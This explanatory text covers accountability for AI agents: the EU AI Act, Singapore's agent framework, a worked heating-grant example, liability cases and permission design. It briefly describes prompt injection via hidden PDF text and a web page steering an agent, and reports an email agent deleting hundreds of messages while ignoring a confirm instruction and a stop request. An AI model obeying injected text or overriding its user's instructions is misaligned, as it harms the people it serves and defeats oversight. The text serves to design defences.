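# Keeping AI Tools Accountable: Limits on Authority, Human Oversight, Audit Trails and Appeals

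## AI tools, the people around them and what accountability requires

Companies and public bodies now give AI systems work that people used to do, often with the power to make payments, delete files, send letters or help decide who gets a benefit. Accountability for such a system means having arrangements that let someone find out what it did, make the people responsible for it explain themselves, and get mistakes corrected.

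An AI tool is an AI system that people use for tasks they set and that has no authority to decide its own purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This covers programs that only advise, such as one that ranks job applications for a manager, as well as programs that act.

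An agent is an AI tool that carries out several steps by itself, using other software to act. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed stricter definition, but most current agents have the same parts. The central part is a language model, which takes an instruction in ordinary language and writes a plan. Software around the model turns each step of the plan into an action, such as a database query, a payment order or an email. The model receives the result and writes the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Developers usually add a log and controls, such as access restrictions and points where a person must give approval.

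### What a tool may do and how far it decides by itself

People tend to call an agent "autonomous" as if that settled how dangerous it is. IMDA separates two things that the word runs together. An agent's range of actions (IMDA's term is "action-space") is everything it can do with the software and the permissions it has. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own way to the goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much people take part. The two can vary independently, as four simple examples show:

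| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range of actions** | A tool looks up an applicant's income in one database and fills in a fixed checklist | A research agent plans its own searches through an archive that it can read but not change |
| **Wide range of actions** | An agent can pay, edit records and send letters, but follows a script and waits for a clerk's yes at each step | An agent has a browser and an employee's login, and the instruction to clear the backlog as it sees fit |

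The agent in the last cell is a computer-use agent. It can scroll, click and type wherever a person with the same login could, so nobody has listed its possible actions in advance.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, and can take over at any moment. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as before a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, it acts without approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. The range of actions an agent is allowed to take therefore probably deserves attention first, because it limits the damage the agent can do when no one is watching.

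### The people around the tool

In a hypothetical case, a public agency runs an AI agent that handles 1,000 applications for heating grants a day. The agent approves 600, at an average of 200 euros each, so it commits 120,000 euros a day. It refuses the other 400, and 20 of those refusals are wrong. The agency employs four reviewers, who each have six hours a day to check refusals, or 24 hours in total. No one at the agency knows in advance which 20 refusals are wrong.

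If the agency bought the agent from a software company, that company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both are legal terms from Article 3. A provider may also put a system into service "for own use", so an agency that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of each.

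The user is the person who gives the tool its task, here the official who hands the agent the day's applications. An overseer is someone whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop the tool, here the four reviewers. An affected person is anyone whose interests the tool's output or action touches, whether or not they use it. Here that means all 1,000 applicants and arguably the people who share a cold flat with them. Article 3 has no separate entry for any of these roles.

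These people want different things. The agency wants the queue cleared by evening. The company wants a satisfied customer and as few legal duties as possible, which gives it a reason to describe its product's purpose narrowly. Reviewers have many cases to get through, and agreeing with the agent is usually faster than working out why it is wrong. If the 20 wrongly refused grants would have been of average size, the errors leave the agency with 4,000 euros a day that should have gone to 20 households. An auditor may find a wrong grant in the accounts, but a wrong refusal leaves no payment to find and may never come to light unless a reviewer catches it or the applicant complains.

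The people with the most at stake in an error are badly placed to complain about it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe applicants for essential benefits as typically dependent on those benefits and vulnerable in relation to the authority that decides. Meanwhile, those who could do something about an error have little incentive to look for it.

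### What it means to hold someone to account

"Accountability" is a loose word, partly because people use it for two different things. The Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). His later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes the two meanings. One is a virtue we praise in an official or an organisation, and the other is a mechanism through which somebody can call an actor to account. A company that advertises its "accountable AI" is claiming the virtue, but a refused applicant needs the mechanism to challenge the decision effectively.

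Bovens defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose a refused applicant takes the heating agency to court. The agency must tell the court what it did and why. The judge can ask where the income figure came from and whether any official looked at the file. She then rules, and may order the agency to pay or to decide again.

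The forum does not have to be the actor's superior. A minister who delegated power to the agency can call it to account, but so can a court that delegated none. Bovens's examples of forums include audit offices, parliaments and journalists.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, even if no sanction is possible. Bovens thinks that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is merely passing on information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because in many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone and still gets people redress. Bad publicity can also count as a consequence.

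Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. An agency that publishes its agent's error rate is being transparent, and a forum may well need that figure, but publishing it does not oblige any particular body to read it, ask about it or act on it. Consulting applicants before the launch does not qualify either, because Bovens classes consultation as an input to policy, whereas an actor gives account after the fact.

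The agent itself can do part of what accountability requires of an actor. It can write an explanation on request, often a fluent one, and a judge could question it. But it can't face consequences, because it has no money to pay a fine and no post to lose. Switching it off changes how the agency works, and the agency has to deal with the effects.

Bovens accepts organisations as actors, although they are not human either. Unlike an AI system, an organisation has a budget and officers whom a parliament can summon and a minister can replace, and those officers can change how it behaves in future. Legislators could in principle give an AI system legal personality and a bank account, but the money would still have to come from whoever set it up. People would therefore still bear the loss, now capped at the amount they had chosen to put in. Under Article 3, EU law currently defines providers and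 deployers as persons, authorities, agencies or other bodies. IMDA likewise states that "Humans must remain accountable" and warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when several firms and departments each handle part of the work.

An official who must answer for the agent's refusals did not make those decisions herself, so she needs records of how they were made. She also needs limits, set beforehand, on what the agent may do, because without them neither she nor the court has a standard for judging its actions. Oversight requires someone with enough time and authority to catch errors while they are still easy to correct. Applicants need a way to object and, when they turn out to be right, to have the decision reversed. Bovens's mechanism is mostly retrospective, but he adds that accountability also helps prevention, which is the purpose that limits and oversight mainly serve.

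### Duties and dates in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, much of this is slowly becoming a legal duty. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but subject to special duties. Limited-risk systems come next, and most of the rest pose little or no risk.

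A system can become high-risk by two routes. One runs through product safety: the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws in the Act's Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment. The other runs through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
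- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The heating grant almost certainly falls under the fifth area. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The European Commission's draft guidelines list benefits for access to energy as an example. But the Commission excludes tax remission from point 5(a), reasoning that it is not a benefit as such, so a government that delivered the same 200 euros as a tax rebate might fall outside the category.

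Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on what the provider intends the system for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the category. A provider also cannot avoid the category by splitting the work among several linked agents, since the Commission would assess them together as one system.

Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, are exempt, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission reads the exemption strictly. It considers even a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one applicant's file to be high-risk, although the handler makes the decision. An agent that itself refuses 400 people a day would almost certainly not qualify.

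The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, have the system's conformity assessed and keep monitoring it after the sale. It must also build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. A deployer that is a public authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A person seriously affected by a decision may have a right to an explanation from the deployer.

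A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If the agency uses a general office agent to decide grants, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and the provider's duties pass to the agency. Under the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original company must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the agency responsible for a system whose weaknesses it has no right to learn about.

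Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

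| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only once its design changes significantly |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | On a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

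The rule for existing systems is generous because it applies to a system's type and model. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit into service before the deadline, it may keep supplying units of the same design on the old terms. A private firm with an unchanged system has no final date for compliance. Only systems meant for public authorities have one, in 2030. How much this matters for agents depends on what counts as a significant change of design, and in particular on whether replacing the underlying language model does, since providers replace those often.

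Some parts of the Act already bind the heating agency. The bans on most of the prohibited practices have applied since February 2025, as has a duty concerning staff's understanding of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that employers once had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but since July have only had to support its development. If the agency started its agent this month and did not change its design, the high-risk duties would not bind it until August 2030. Until then, a refused applicant depends mostly on national administrative law and data protection law.

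## Deciding what to hand over and who answers for it

Before the heating agency switches on its agent, someone has to decide which tasks to give it. "Grant decisions" is too broad a category for this, because it covers reading documents, looking up incomes, writing to applicants, paying grants and refusing them. A mistake in one of these tasks can do far more harm than a mistake in another.

### Judging a task

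In its non-binding framework for agents, IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad an error would be and how likely it is. The damage depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Errors are more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complicated, several agents interact, or an outside company runs the agent and the deployer can't see much of how it works.

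Contact with the outside world makes an agent riskier. An agent that sends data to other systems can leak it, and one that reads material from strangers is open to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. Heating applications all come from strangers, so a fraudster could add a line of white text to a PDF saying that the income check is complete and the agent should proceed to payment.

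Reversibility is the factor people are most likely to misjudge. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also says a change is hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract. A wrong refusal can leave a flat unheated in January. It looks harmless by IMDA's standard because the agency can always pay later, but a payment in April doesn't undo the harm. A wrong approval arguably does less harm, because the agency can ask for its 200 euros back, although the household may have spent them on gas by then.

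IMDA also points out that some work doesn't suit an agent and is better left to software that follows fixed rules. The agency may need a language model to read a crumpled payslip, but it has no reason to use the same model to check whether an income of 14,200 is above a threshold of 14,000.

### How one company sorted its work

IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

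About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who asked confirms or disputes it, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent investigates and writes up a fix, but an engineer has to approve it before anything happens. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software. Dayos completed the replacement in 45 days and says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

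The case study is decent evidence that a company can sort its work like this, but it gives no error rates, so it is weak evidence that Dayos sorted its work correctly. The tiers also seem to overlap. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, though granting an access request would often involve modifying permissions.

A bigger problem for anyone copying the scheme is that they may lack a safeguard in Dayos's lowest tier, where users report failures with almost no effort from Dayos. An employee whose password still doesn't work will complain within minutes, because she is both the user and the person affected, and she knows whether the agent succeeded. A refused grant applicant is not the agent's user, usually doesn't know how it calculated her income, and may simply believe the letter.

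Another of IMDA's cases divides the work by step instead of by type of request. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to help establish where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports, draft a memo and check it. Staff then validate the memo, and the agents have no authority to accept a client or approve credit. Dividing the work by step suits grant decisions better, because agents can do the reading, which is most of the labour, and leave staff the final decision, where most of the harm can occur.

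### Sorting the heating agent's tasks

A reasonable division for the heating agency could look like this:

| Task | What an error does | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt, ask for a missing payslip | Wastes some of the applicant's time | The agent alone |
| Read the documents and record the income | Carries over into every later step | The agent alone, but a mismatch with the tax register goes to a person |
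| Approve a grant of normal size | Costs the agency about 200 euros | The agent alone, up to a daily total, with a sample checked afterwards |
| Approve an unusually large grant | Costs more, and may be a sign of fraud | A person, on the agent's draft |
| Refuse a grant | Leaves a household without money for heating, perhaps without anyone noticing | A person, on the agent's draft |
| Change the bank account on a file | May send the money to a thief | Never the agent |
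| Reclaim a grant or report an applicant for fraud | Puts a household in debt or under investigation | Never the agent |
| Change the eligibility rules or its own limits | Affects every applicant | Never the agent |

The third row is open to argument because it lets an agent give away public money unsupervised, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it. If the daily total is capped a little above the usual 120,000 euros, and software outside the agent enforces the cap, a successful attack can't empty the budget overnight.

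Refusals are harder. They clearly need a person, but the four reviewers have only 24 working hours a day between them, which is 3.6 minutes for each of 400 refusals. In that time a reviewer can check whether an income figure matches the register, but probably can't work out whether an adult son away at college counts as part of the household. Giving each refusal 15 minutes would take 100 hours a day, or 17 reviewers.

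So the agency fails Dayos's third question, whether a person can realistically review each step. It can hire more reviewers, give the agent fewer applications, or let the agent approve the clear cases and pass everything else to clerks, as it presumably did before. A shortage of reviewers is a reason not to let the agent refuse people by itself, since refusals are more dangerous when fewer errors come to light.

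Some risk remains after any sorting. IMDA advises organisations to evaluate the remaining risk and decide whether it is tolerable. That works well enough for a company that risks its own servers. At the heating agency, however, the agency decides what risk is tolerable, while the people it wrongly refuses go cold. That is a good reason to have one identifiable official write down the expected number of wrong refusals and sign for it.

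### An owner, and overseers who can say no

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility inside an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit their access to data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. This division is sensible, but an organisation could assign all four roles and still have nobody who answers for the result.

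PwC Singapore's arrangement, another of the framework's cases, is better in one respect, because it makes a "use case owner" responsible for ensuring adequate human oversight. The firm uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Its technology team builds and maintains the application, its risk team advises on controls, and the employees who use a draft have to check it. The owner sits above them, confirms that the application is appropriate for its purpose, and remains accountable for its responsible use. The owner is therefore at fault if the checkers have no time to check.

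At the heating agency, the owner should probably be the head of the grants department. The owner needs the power to hire reviewers, to reduce the number of applications that go through the agent, and to switch the agent off when something goes wrong, without first persuading anyone who has promised the minister a shorter queue. The head of IT knows more about the software but lacks the first two powers.

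Overseers need the power to refuse. Since almost every organisation will say its reviewers have this power, a more useful test is whether refusing takes more effort than agreeing. A reviewer who can accept an agent's draft with one click but must write a paragraph and get a countersignature to reject it will accept a lot of drafts when she is tired. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions an organisation could require a written justification for both approvals and rejections, which at least makes the effort equal. When its high-risk duties start, the EU AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority and support as well as training.

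Responsibility is also divided between the provider and the deployer, and often among other parties. The company that sold the heating agent may rely on one firm that trained the language model, another that runs the platform and several that supply connected tools. The agency may have a contract with only one of these companies. IMDA recommends that contracts cover security, performance and data protection, and that deployers ask suppliers to disclose the agent's capabilities and provide logs of the tools it used. If the supplier refuses, the deployer should consider giving the agent less to do.

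A workable rule is that each party answers for what only it can see or change. The provider knows how the agent failed in testing and when it is about to replace the underlying model, so it should have to disclose both. The agency needs to know about a replacement because it tested the old model. The agency chooses the tasks, settings and number of reviewers, so it can't blame the provider for those choices.

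Whether an agency can get such a contract depends on its bargaining power. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems. Deployers are often weaker and worse placed to spot a risk, and the committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. This is a good principle, but that won't always be the developer, since no developer can prevent an agency from giving four people the work of 17.

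### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also shift downwards inside an organisation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something she had little control over. Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

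One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in manual control at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Many later accounts focused on their errors. Elish argues that automation had left pilots with little practice at this kind of flying, and that they then had to take over when flying was especially difficult.

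The pilots did make those errors, and we can't tell from a few well-chosen accidents how often blame is misplaced. The idea is still useful because a manager can use it to check whether a person's share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control.

An organisation can look for this on its own chart before anything goes wrong. For each person involved with the tool, it can write down what she could have changed before an error and what would happen to her afterwards. At the heating agency, for example, a reviewer signs every refusal. She handles 100 a day, and on average five of the agent's drafts are wrong. She can't change her caseload, the agent's settings or the number of colleagues she has. Yet if a newspaper finds a pensioner in an unheated flat, her signature is on the file, while the head of the department, who could have changed all three, isn't named on it.

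Well-meant monitoring can make this worse. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since rare overrides and fast responses may mean they are rubber-stamping. It also suggests using data to find "outlier" reviewers. The figures are useful, but a manager who sees a reviewer spending three minutes on a file may conclude that she is careless, when the agency gave her only about that long. The owner should therefore have to explain the figures for the whole team, and a reviewer should answer only for files she had time to read.

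### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than bad organisation. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can specify how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the instructions becomes responsible for the result. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in ways neither of them can predict, so neither has enough control to deserve blame, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and concluded that it would be unethical to use a weapon if nobody could justly be held responsible for the war crimes it might commit.

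Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Most current agents do so only in a limited way, but his premise doesn't really depend on it, because nobody can list in advance everything a language model will write.

The usual reply is that the law has never required this much control. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer pays when its delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist, even if no manager was in the van. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin apply the same idea to AI. They argue that because a program has no intentions for a court to examine, courts should hold the people and companies that make and use it to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

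The disagreement is mostly about what a person has to control to be responsible. The head of the heating agency could easily foresee that the agent would misread some pension statements, though not that it would misread a particular widow's, and she ran it anyway because it saved money. For compensation, control over that risk seems enough. It would be odd if an agency could avoid paying for its errors by choosing a tool that makes them unpredictably.

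But having to pay doesn't make someone guilty. If a law punishes only intentional wrongdoing and no person intended the result, there may still be nobody to punish. Some of the gap therefore remains, and it came up in an American court in 2024.

### The airline's chatbot and laws against the autonomy defence

The best-known case against a deployer is a dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada over less than a thousand dollars. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's reply was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was false. According to another page of the site, which the chatbot had linked to, the airline gave no reduction after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution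 Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

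Other courts don't have to follow this tribunal, and its ruling rests on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence if it gave the same wrong answer. Still, the case shows that a tribunal may readily reject a deployer's argument that its software is to blame.

California has since written that attitude into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law also creates no new liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may well try to recast the autonomy argument as one about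 foreseeability, and it isn't clear how courts will respond.

Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a law in force since October bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Elsewhere, parliaments are still making recommendations. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in regulation. An Australian parliamentary committee published its final report on AI in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. The report proposes an AI safety regulator, and none of its recommendations are law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, a manager at the software company Asana describes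 the committee as calling for a risk-based framework with accountability and human oversight.

### When the applicant sues the provider

These rules deal mainly with excuses and don't settle whether an affected person can directly sue the company that made the tool. The leading American case on that question is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and got none of them. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person had read the application.

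American discrimination law covers employers, which the statutes define to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on its behalf. The alleged agent here is Workday, not its software. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that it could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated a traditional function, like rejecting candidates, to its tools. She saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating to software and delegating to a human.

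At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor wasn't covered either, nobody would be liable, which the judge considered "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". This is close to Matthias's gap, except that here the vendor intended the harm and the law might not have held it liable.

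The decision came at an early stage, when a court has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Later rulings have mostly worked out where the provider's responsibility ends (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software isn't the employer's agent. The court applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it let applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim as a group, but only if their applications went through Workday's AI features. If an employer used only criteria it had chosen itself, the screening counts as the employer's own act. In a separate ruling, a judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the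 state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse to allow class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That last argument seems weak as a defence of the tools. The outcomes are rejection or silence, which is how most job applications end, and discrimination would show up as some groups of applicants getting those outcomes more often than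 others.

The plaintiffs have trouble showing that. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. In July, according to Strydom, the court found that Workday didn't possess the data either, because it sits in customer accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also treated Workday's bias tests of one feature as confidential legal work. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages.

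Each of these rulings may be correct, but together they mean that a person can have the right to sue a provider without being able to get the records that would prove her case, which are spread across hundreds of employers. If the judge breaks up the group after the hearing on 9 March 2027, each applicant would also have to pursue the claim alone.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has tried to solve this problem of proof with a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act.

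An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

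It wouldn't have helped them with their actual complaint, though, and it does little for a refused grant applicant. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a household wrongly missing out on 200 euros, and discrimination alone doesn't give rise to a claim. If someone in the cold flat became ill, she could in theory bring a claim, but would have to connect the illness to a defect in the agent.

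The European Commission had proposed a second directive, on AI and liability for fault, which would have eased the burden of proof in other kinds of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The 20 households wrongly refused each day therefore have little recourse against the provider, and their main claim is against the agency, to have the decision changed.

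## Turning limits on authority into enforced permissions

The heating agency now has a table of what its agent may do, but nothing yet stops the agent from doing something else. The easiest fix is to copy the table into the agent's instructions. That probably works most of the time, so the agency might rely on it until it fails.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her email agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. longform.social's *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, a public comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the researcher was Meta's director of AI alignment and that the agent, an open-source program named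 OpenClaw, deleted hundreds of emails in February 2026. The comment is second-hand and uses the incident to argue for a technical approach, so its explanation of the cause calls for some caution.

The explanation is at least plausible. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software around it replaces older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. According to the comment, the summary left out the instruction to confirm. The agent still had full permissions over the mailbox, so the mail service carried out the deletions.

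Such an instruction only changes what the model is likely to write, even if better software protects it from compaction and a better model follows it more reliably. The agent's permissions determine what the mail service will carry out. If they had covered only reading and labelling, losing the instruction would not have harmed her inbox.

That limit also blocks useful work, since an agent that can't delete anything can't clear an inbox. A compromise would be to let the agent move messages to a folder that only the researcher can empty. Instructions are still useful within the limits. The heating agent can't do its job without the eligibility rules in its instructions, and an agent that rarely attempts something forbidden causes fewer interruptions.

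### An identity of its own

An agent can be limited separately from its user only if other systems can tell the two apart, and often they can't. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes how people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. If the heating agent logs in as the official who runs it, it has all her rights, and nobody can tell from the login whether she or the agent acted.

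NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The official's agency can then give the agent fewer rights than she has, and withdraw them without locking her out of her own account. Six national cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries published joint guidance on agents in May 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the guidance treats excessive privileges as a primary concern. Enterprise Security Tech summarises the advice as giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

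The type of credential matters too. Many developers give an agent an API key, a long string of characters that lets one program use another. A key works for anyone who holds it, usually gives broad access and often stays valid for a long time. NIST warns that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer credential is a token, a digital pass that expires quickly and works for only one service. The service can also require cryptographic proof that the program presenting the token is the one it was issued to, so a thief can't use a copy.

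### Delegation instead of impersonation

An agent with its own identity still has to show whom it is acting for. If it has no way to do so, an employee's agent may present her token to the customer database, and every log then records the action as hers. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at two in the morning because a web page contained an instruction to do so. To the security team, this looks like a legitimate export by the employee herself.

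South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with explicit delegation. A standard for doing so, RFC 8693, has existed since January 2020. It extends OAuth, the most widely used system for letting one program access a service on a person's behalf, and allows a single token to identify both the person and the agent. The heating agent's token for making payments could contain these fields:

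| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Official 217 | Identifies the person whose authority the agent uses |
| `act` | Grant agent 3 | Identifies the agent making the request |
| `aud` | Payments system | Prevents use of the token anywhere else |
| `scope` | Create grant payments | Sets the permitted operation |
| `authorization_details` | At most 400 euros, to the account on an approved file | Sets finer limits |
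| `exp` | 10:15 today | Makes the token expire |

The agency's authorisation server signs the token, so the payments system can detect any alteration. If a wrong payment goes out, the log shows the agent as the actor and the official as the person who delegated to it. This gives her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, but only if the payments system records both fields. Darinor believes most agent software still impersonates its users.

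The agent shouldn't automatically inherit all of the official's rights. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a deployer may prohibit something a user asks for, and may also run tools that some users have no right to use. The agent should therefore be able to do only what the official's rights and the agency's rules both allow. Official 217 may be entitled to change the bank account on a file, but the agency's table doesn't allow the agent to do this, so the agent's tokens should never include that permission.

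Delegation tokens don't fit computer-use agents, which often work in a browser where the user has already logged in. South observes that these agents bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces. An agency that wants enforceable limits has a good reason to avoid such agents wherever a service offers a programming interface.

### Restricting resources, operations, amounts, purpose and duration

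Security engineers follow a principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. For the heating agent, the agency could set these limits:

| Kind of limit | Limit for the heating agent |
|---|---|
| Resources | The application files assigned to it today, and the tax register entries of those applicants |
| Operations | Read documents, record income, approve a grant, draft a refusal |
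| Amount | 400 euros a payment, 20,000 euros an hour, 150,000 euros a day |
| Purpose | Only grants for applications that the agency has received and not yet paid |
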